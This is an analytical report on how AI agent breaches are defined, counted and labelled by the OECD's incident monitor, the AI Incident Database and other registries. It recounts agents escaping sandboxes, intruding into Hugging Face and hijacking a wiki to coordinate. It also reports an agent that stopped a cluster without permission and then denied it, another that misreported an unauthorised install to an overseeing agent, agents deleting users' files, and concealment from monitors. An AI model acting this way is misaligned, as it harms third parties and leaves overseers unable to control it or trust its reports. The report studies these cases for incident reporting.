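The idea of a continuous episode works well for the closely connected actions in AISI's test, but less well for a habit with no obvious beginning or end, such as the Claude models' use of link shorteners in unrelated tasks. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem with "standing conditions", ongoing harms spread across many people, which reporting rules built around separate events tend to miss. The OECD's definition suits habits better than those rules do because it includes a "circumstance" as well as an event. If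 a habit could plausibly lead to harm, one record could describe it as a hazard without counting each occasion.

Recording the actions of many agents as one event can hide how much exposure there was. If 700 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of escaping during a run, the chance that at least one escapes is about 50%. Bouke points out that agents may not be independent even if they never communicate, because they may share a model or a difficult task. If the degree of dependence is unknown, the chance that at least one escapes could be anywhere between 0.1% and 70%. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did communicate, and sharing what they found may have changed how likely each one was to overstep or to stop. A record of "one intrusion" is much more useful if it includes how many agents were running and whether they could exchange messages.

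The most practical solution is to keep one record per episode that lists the numbers of agents, runs and actions involved. Readers could then count whichever unit suited their question. This would fit the OECD's wording, but countries would still have to agree on what an episode is before comparing totals.

### Discovery after the fact

A record keeper can't classify a breach that nobody has found. OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's access to the Australian statistics portal, and the public heard about it 44 days after that. In another case in Bouke's audit, an agent uploaded files to a public hosting service in October 2025 so that it could cite them, and this became public only in September 2026. The reports give no detection date for most of the incidents that occurred in evaluations, so readers can't tell how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure.

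Evidence of an event may be deleted before anyone notices the event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days because it still had the transcript of its own test. A customer's transcript of a similar event might have been deleted six weeks earlier under the default policy.

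Early accounts of a breach can understate the harm, as they did for the Hugging Face intrusion, or wrongly blame an agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* cites a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The OECD's definitions don't stop anyone from revising a label, but they don't distinguish a provisional label from a final one. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that makes this distinction. It links initial, follow-up and final reports with a shared identifier, and lets people mark dates and some estimates of harm as known, estimated or unknown. It also has separate dates for an incident's start, detection and end.

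The end date is hard to define. Sidhu and colleagues note that in the European Commission's draft template it could mean the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped. Their own template uses the day the system returned to normal. AISI stopped its agents on 28 July, but GitHub still had to remove accounts and files they had left behind. A record with only one end date could not show both when the agents stopped and when the cleanup finished.

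### When the agent is the source

Record keepers often rely on an agent's own account of its actions, which can be incomplete. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a test in which the model Muse-Glimmer worked as an operations assistant for a fictional robotics company. Its instructions required prior approval for high-impact actions. The agent stopped a computing cluster that it was not allowed to stop, asked for permission afterwards and was refused. It then reported that it had not stopped the cluster. The researchers knew this was false because the simulated environment kept its own log.

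A report can also mislead when most of its details are accurate. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that began installing software without approval. When the lead researcher told it to stop, it admitted the error and explained that it had misread the word "continué" as permission. Eighteen hours later, it told a second agent responsible for oversight that the installation had failed because it lacked administrator privileges, and asked for a better way to manage such software. It didn't mention that nobody had authorised the installation.

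Someone relying on that message would record a technical fault, when the restriction on privileges had worked as it should and blocked the agent's attempt. It is unclear whether the agent meant to mislead, but the record would be wrong either way.

Concealment also distorts statistics. If an agent makes ten out-of-scope attempts and hides five, it appears half as likely to overstep as it is. According to Bouke, the effect of concealment depends on the monitor. If the monitor can end a run, concealment lets the run continue and gives the agent more chances to escape. If the monitor only observes, concealment removes events from the data without changing the run.

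Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may also manipulate logs if someone has programmed or compromised them to do so. They recommend tamper-resistant records but consider the completeness of reports an unsolved problem. At a minimum, an investigator should have a log that the agent could not edit. The agent's own account is still useful, because a contradiction between it and the log is evidence of concealment.

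### What reporting schemes ask for

#### The OECD's common reporting framework

Report forms could record many of these missing facts. The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria. Perset and colleagues selected them from 88 candidates in four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. Ten of the criteria appear in at least three of those resources, and the other 19 fill gaps.

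Seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. Even a person reporting a harmless breach has to choose a type of harm. The severity options run from hazard to disaster and include "other" but not "unknown". The only date field is optional and is for the first known occurrence, so there is no field for when somebody detected the event.

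None of the 29 criteria covers an agent's permissions. The options under "usage rights" are types of software licence. Another field records the system's maximum level of autonomy, from supporting a human to acting without one. This describes what the system could do, which may differ from what it did, since an agent that can act alone may still have had a human's approval for the critical step. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both the autonomy the system's designers intended and the autonomy it had during the event. They give the example of an agent that writes code exposing private data and a human who then approves the code.

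The framework also has no field for blocked attempts or for whether the agent stopped by itself. Its "actions taken" field includes "ceasing", but this refers to the organisation's response. AISI could use the field to report that it ended every run, but would have to use the free-text description to report that an agent recognised a real target and stopped by itself. This omission is significant because agents differ in whether they stop. According to Bouke, Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions during a cybersecurity evaluation once it recognised that the target was real.

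#### The proposal for analysing agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues designed their proposal for agents and say it can also be used for hazards. They look for causes in how developers built the system, the context in which it worked, and flaws in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. The context includes excessive access to tools. In one of their examples, an agent with remote access to a user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable.

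One proposal divides the necessary information between a report and records that the developer keeps for investigators. The report would list each tool, the actions it enabled and whether access required a password or key. The developer's records would show how the agent obtained access, what it attempted and which errors it met, such as a paywall. Records of blocked attempts would therefore often be available to investigators but missing from the report.

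Permissions are harder to reconstruct because the user may be the only person who knows which accounts the agent was allowed to use. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer this information. They propose no separate field for stopping, though an investigator could usually find this in a complete activity log. The division protects private data reasonably well, but it relies on somebody opening an investigation before the developer deletes the log.

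#### The Agent Incident Registry

The registry covers events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues record whether the agent itself acted, how independently it did so, which safeguards were present and whether something bypassed them. They also separate actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. Of 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. That share depends heavily on who publishes, rising to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

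The registry has a field for tool access, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources don't describe how safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues observe that controls that hold are "seldom reported". The structure they describe has no field for whether the agent stopped.

Adding a label for autonomy can also mislead without information about how events became public. In the registry, actual harm occurred in 8% of the 336 records for AI assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. But researchers often report weaknesses in assistants before anyone exploits them, while the autonomous systems appear more often in real failures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted all 487 records to the same mix of disclosure routes, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous systems. Some of the underlying groups are very small, so the adjusted figures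 are only a rough check, but they suggest that the original gap is poor evidence that autonomy causes harm.

| Scheme | Agent's permissions | Blocked attempts | Whether the agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | No field; maximum autonomy only | No field | No field; "ceasing" refers to the organisation's response |
| Ezell and colleagues' proposal | Partly in the report; more in retained records and from users | In retained records | Often clear from the activity log, but no separate field |
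| Agent Incident Registry | Field for tool access, unknown in every record | Partly, through fields on safeguards; sources usually silent | No field described |

Bouke proposes a shorter list for incident reports that covers whether the agent could have completed its task within scope, whether it had a way to stop and used it, what allowed the effect to occur, how many agents were involved and how they communicated, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. This would fill most of the gaps in the OECD's form. The list omits the number of blocked attempts, which is needed to calculate both a and b. Bouke's more detailed record, with one row for every attempt, includes that number.

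### Whether a definition should do this work

Defenders of the OECD can reply that a definition doesn't have to cover everything a report form records. Police record a driver's speed after a road accident, for example, even though the definition of a road accident doesn't mention it. Adding permissions, failed attempts and stopping behaviour to the definition of an AI hazard would make it much harder to apply, especially in the first days after an event, when few people know these details. The OECD can also add a question to a form without reopening a definition that many governments have discussed.

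The OECD's own framework supports this defence. Perset and colleagues say that it mainly defines a data format, and that others may add questions or make more of them mandatory for their own purposes. They also accept that some regulators may want more information about causes from people with privileged access. A regulator could adopt Bouke's list without changing the definitions.

This answers the complaint about causes almost completely and most of the complaint about time, but it is less convincing on counting. A form can record that an intrusion involved 700 agents, but the phrase "series of events" doesn't settle whether to file one form or 700. A short counting rule in the OECD's guidance would help more than another field on the form.

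The defence also assumes that somebody reports the breach. If a government requires reports only of incidents and hazards, breaches that are neither can go unreported, which is part of the case for recording breaches in their own right. The missing reports would also skew the statistics. Barriers stop 95% of the guarded agent's out-of-scope attempts. If its operator reported only the ones that got through, every attempt in the register would be a success, and a regulator could easily conclude that the barriers had never worked.

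## How the OECD's own monitor has labelled agent breaches

AIM, the OECD's monitor, finds events in the news rather than from filed reports, and AI models classify each one as an incident or a hazard. Its entries are therefore useful evidence of how the definitions work when software applies them thousands of times using only press coverage. The labels for agent breaches are inconsistent. AIM has labelled the intrusion into Hugging Face an incident in some entries and a hazard in others.

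### How an event gets its label

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The OECD describes what follows:

1. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads a summary of each remaining event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
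2. The models then label each article separately, using its content. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label among them. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are hazards.
3. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles. These come from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
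4. The same model compares the new event with the ten existing ones that have the most similar summaries, and decides whether to group them.

Each entry also has a short AI-generated reason for its label. The OECD's account doesn't explain how a model produces the reason or which articles it uses. The account may be slightly out of date, because it lists three labels while many of the reasons mention two more, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use".

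AIM adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events, so a story that stays in the news for months is likely to be split across several.

Every AIM entry has a notice that its contents "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD". The OECD also doesn't independently verify the news reports. A label is therefore evidence of how one automated procedure applies the definitions, and the people who wrote the definitions might disagree with that label.

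On 12 November 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) gave a combined total of about 18,935 incidents and hazards. In spring 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so hazards were then about 37% of the total. AIM tracks media coverage of incidents and hazards, and its front page calls it an "automated media discourse monitor".

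### Twelve entries on Hugging Face and related breaches

AIM labelled its first four entries on the Hugging Face intrusion as incidents, but for different reasons. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI said its models were responsible, cites harm to property and to the company's assets. The next day's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, cites disruption of critical infrastructure. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) cites both harm to property and disruption. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) treats the security breach itself as the harm.

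The reason given on 21 July is the weakest of these. The OECD accepts that critical infrastructure can include non-physical systems, but its examples are financial and electoral systems, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously comparable. The entry's list of harm types includes property and reputation but not infrastructure.

The OECD's monitor also labels four later entries as incidents. *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* covers the agents' message board. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) combines the intrusion with cases involving Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports an investigation by Alabama and cites harm to "the AI ecosystem", which is not on the OECD's list of harms.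 *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* is mainly about DseWiki, a programming site that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages, and describes the site as critical online infrastructure.

The monitor labels the other four entries as hazards. The oddest is *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face*, dated 27 August. According to its summary, a model escaped its sandbox, reached Hugging Face's servers and disrupted operations. Yet the reason given for the label is that no harm has occurred, and it discusses only a new mode that lets Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work for days without supervision. The entry probably combines a story about a new product with background on the intrusion.

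The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* has a similar problem. Its summary reports breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, another technology company, but the reason given for its label is that "no direct harm has occurred yet". The summary also states that no agents left OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with breaches at two other companies.

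The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* bases its label on warnings about uncontrollable AI and the need for regulation. The OECD's *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings* bases its label on the future risks of AI that improves itself, although its summary describes 700 agents that had already escaped.

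| OECD entry, 2026 | What the summary describes | Label | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | An agent's breach of Hugging Face | Incident | Harm to property and company assets |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face | Incident | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 25 July | An attack on Hugging Face lasting several days | Incident | Harm to property; disruption |
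| 28 July | Breaches of Hugging Face and four other platforms | Incident | Security breach |
| 31 July | Breaches at Hugging Face and Modal | Hazard | No direct harm yet |
| 6 August | Agents coordinating attacks on OpenAI and Hugging Face | Incident | Unauthorised access; harm to property |
| 10 August | Models from four developers breaching outside services | Incident | Unauthorised access and attempted harm |
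| 10 August | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacking outside companies | Hazard | Warnings about future AI; no harm described |
| 23 August | Models from three developers attacking outside platforms | Incident | Harm to property and "the AI ecosystem" |
| 27 August | Disruption at Hugging Face during trials of a Codex feature | Hazard | No harm yet; the feature could lead to some |
| 6 September | The takeover of DseWiki and the attack on Hugging Face | Incident | Disruption of "critical online infrastructure" |
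| 7 September | 700 escaped agents and a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist | Hazard | Future risks; no harm yet |

### Why the same breach got two labels

In all four hazard entries on the Hugging Face intrusion, the stated reason for the label is that no harm had happened or that the article described none. Someone could accept that the agents got in and still read the definitions as not listing unauthorised access as a harm, but none of the entries gives that reason. The entry of 31 July even gives breaches of security as an example of a harm that might come later, so the model would presumably have chosen "incident" if it had detected the breaches in the summary.

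The labels seem to depend on what the articles emphasise. AIM's voting rule makes this likely. Suppose two articles reconstruct a break-in and three report a politician's reaction to it. If the models label those three as hazards, AIM labels the event a hazard, even though all five articles are about the same break-in.

The four-day limit probably makes this worse. Newspapers first report what happened and later cover hearings, warnings and new products, and AIM can give each new batch of articles its own entry. The first four entries in the table are all incidents, while the next eight are evenly split. This fits that explanation, though twelve entries are too few to establish a trend.

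The same mismatch appears in entries unrelated to agents exceeding their permissions, so the problem doesn't seem to be specific to agents. In November, AIM summarised a warning by Hyderabad's police commissioner as a report of AI-assisted attacks "resulting in significant financial fraud", then labelled it a hazard because no actual harm had occurred.

Emphasis doesn't fully explain the labels, though. Another November entry is about Australia creating an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website. The main news is the regulator, but AIM labelled the entry an incident on the grounds that the regulatory plans do not override the earlier breach. By the same reasoning, the congressional story of 10 August would also have been an incident. The models apparently treat background information inconsistently.

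The table's entries were selected because they cover well-known breaches, so the figure of four hazards out of twelve can't be used to estimate AIM's error rate. That would require people to classify a random set of events without seeing AIM's labels. Such a study would be inconvenient because nobody can download AIM in bulk, and its website exports only up to 100 results at a time.

### Attempts labelled as incidents

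In AISI's test, agents attempted to insert malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On the most natural reading of the OECD paper, the attempt was a near miss and therefore a hazard, but AIM labelled the case an incident at least twice.

The OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), dated 5 August, acknowledges that there was "no successful harm" but treats the attempts and the pressure on software maintainers as enough to justify the label. It also cites "harmful intent", which is not part of the OECD's definition. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), dated 20 August, justifies its label by saying the case was "a realized event" and not just a potential risk. This confuses an event that happened with a harm that happened, since every near miss is also a realised event. The summary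 also wrongly says that a British government lab developed the AI, when AISI was only testing other companies' models.

One could defend the label on other grounds, such as the time people spent dealing with the agents or the accounts GitHub had to remove, but AIM's reasons include neither.

The 10 August entry on several developers' models states the rule more explicitly. It treats unauthorised access and attempts to cause harm as sufficient for an incident, even though some of the attacks were "contained without actual damage". An older entry, the OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), stretches the definition further. Researchers had found a flaw that could expose a user's email, OpenAI had fixed it, and nobody had confirmed that an attacker ever used it. The entry nonetheless describes the flaw as fitting the definition of an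 incident because it led to "a significant potential harm", although potential harm defines a hazard.

AIM's reasons also tend to assume that unauthorised access is harm in itself. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) calls such access a form of harm to property without further argument. For Anthropic's first three intrusions, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* cites harm to both rights and property but doesn't say which right. The OECD's 1 September entry on the same intrusions cites only property. The incident label is easy to justify here because the models took credentials and reached live data, but the same reasons would apply to an agent that entered a system, looked around and left without doing anything else.

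The case for property harm is stronger in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), which reports more than 15,000 unauthorised edits, because somebody has to undo them. The summary dates the takeover to spring 2024, probably a mistake for 2026. The entry published two days later reports more than 18,000 messages.

In a smaller case in November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year's worth of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task. He later got the files back, but AIM's models labelled the deletion an incident because the harm was real "even though recovery was possible". That fits the view that a harm needs no minimum size, and "incident" is also the most natural label for the Replit deletion.

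### Hazards without a breach

AIM also labels many events as hazards when no agent has exceeded its permissions. The AIM entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* describes an optional feature that lets Claude send email without the user's confirmation. Nobody had reported a problem with it. The label is defensible because the OECD's definition covers circumstances as well as events, and an agent that can send unchecked email could plausibly embarrass or expose someone.

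The hazard label is harder to defend for the OECD's entry *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments*. It covers a warning by European officials, including Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission. The officials were referring to models that had already escaped. Those escapes might plausibly lead to harm, but a warning about them doesn't, and AIM had separate entries on several such escapes. If AIM counts every speech about a danger as a new hazard, its total will partly reflect how often officials talk about that danger.

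The 20 entries at the top of AIM's front page on 12 November suggest that this is common, though they cover only two days. Thirteen were incidents and seven were hazards, and none of the hazards was a near miss. The hazards included a warning from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, about cyberattacks and a stock market bubble; a forecast of job losses in Germany; Norway's limits on new data centres; and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. Anyone searching AIM's hazards for agents that nearly caused harm would have to get through a lot of unrelated material and would miss AISI's test.

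### How the AIID recorded the same events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no hazard category, so its records cannot conflict in the way AIM's do. They are also easier to follow because human editors maintain them. *Incident 1604* is a single record of the Hugging Face intrusion with 12 reports attached, including the two companies' own disclosures. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, dates the intrusion to 11 July and explains that he inferred this from Hugging Face's account. The notes run from early July to a technical reconstruction published on 25 September. According to them, some of the agents' attempted actions have not been confirmed as successful. New information has been added to the existing record, whereas AIM might have created another entry.

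| Case | In AIM | In the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | At least 11 entries mention it, with both labels | One incident, 12 reports |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | At least two entries, each covering all three; both incidents | Three incidents, 16 reports each |
| AISI's test | At least two entries; both incidents | One incident, 4 reports |

AIM therefore splits one intrusion across many entries and combines three intrusions in one. The AI Incident Database (AIID) does neither in these cases, though its dates are less consistent. Its *AI agent system developers* page dates all three Anthropic intrusions to 30 July, when the company disclosed them, but dates the Hugging Face intrusion to when it happened.

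The AI Incident Database's (AIID) *Incident 1633* covers AISI's test and notes that nobody identified any real-world harm, but still lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed. The test counts as an incident under the AIID's definition, which includes near harm. AIM also labelled it an incident, but on grounds that the OECD's definition doesn't support.

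Some records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) are hard to justify even as near harm. Incident 1613 covers Claude Mythos Preview, which posted details of its sandbox escape on public websites. The record describes no harm from the posts and includes Anthropic's statement that the model did not access its own weights or the company's internal systems. The editors presumably thought that publishing the method was dangerous enough to count as near harm.

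The AIID is also better than Bouke's audit at showing what goes wrong in ordinary use, because it accepts news reports and other submissions from the public. Its records include reports of an agent that deleted most of a startup founder's home directory, another that deleted about 48,000 project files, and a third that tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, after being told to stop. The evidence for these cases is often weaker than the evidence in a developer's own report.

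Kumar and colleagues found no explicit fields for how agents fail in AIM and only optional ones in the AIID, which makes these failures hard to study in either collection. The AI Incident Database's (2026) review of records added between May and July 2026 did group agent cases by what the agents acted on, such as accounts, infrastructure or money, and it included cases from evaluations. Some of AIM's November entries now give a level of autonomy. The entry on the deleted lecture notes is labelled "human-in-the-loop", although the professor evidently wasn't asked before the files were deleted.

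An AIID record can also keep an event in researchers' data when no one has established harm. *Whose Risks Count?* screens for actual harm and would probably remove AISI's case if only AIM had recorded it. The case can stay because the AIID recorded it too.

### Counting without relying on the label

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* doesn't propose a better way to sort incidents from hazards. It recommends starting with a precise question about one kind of event and then searching the databases for matches, whatever labels they have. The question has four parts: who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to it (the opportunity), what to count (the risk event) and over what period (the timeframe). Put together, it reads:

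Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?

The researchers tested this on chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. They found eight matching entries among AIM's American cases for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent increase of almost tenfold. After removing duplicates and general stories about the problem, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. This is a different subject from agent breaches, but it gives some idea of how far AIM's totals can be from the number of separate events.

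They then estimated harm and exposure separately, mainly from OpenAI's published figures. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. The framework sorts trends into four categories, depending on whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. This trend is "mitigating" because exposure rose but harm per exposure fell. The researchers have only medium confidence in that result because they assumed that other chatbots behave like OpenAI's. If the evidence is too weak to support any of the four categories, they recommend calling the trend unclassifiable.

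A similar question for agents might be how many test runs with internet access enter an outside organisation's systems each year. The answer doesn't depend on whether anyone considers unauthorised access a harm. The question stretches the framework a little, because the researchers define a risk event as a countable harm, but they also allow questions about the causes of harm.

The researchers could not classify the trend in cyberattacks, noting that attackers don't declare what they are doing and that failed attacks go unreported. A company testing its own agents is in a much better position to measure a trend. Anthropic's first review found that models had entered outside organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The company would have to search a second year's runs just as thoroughly to learn whether that rate is rising. Its wider scan later found a case the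 first review had missed, so a more thorough search could easily make the models' behaviour seem to have worsened.
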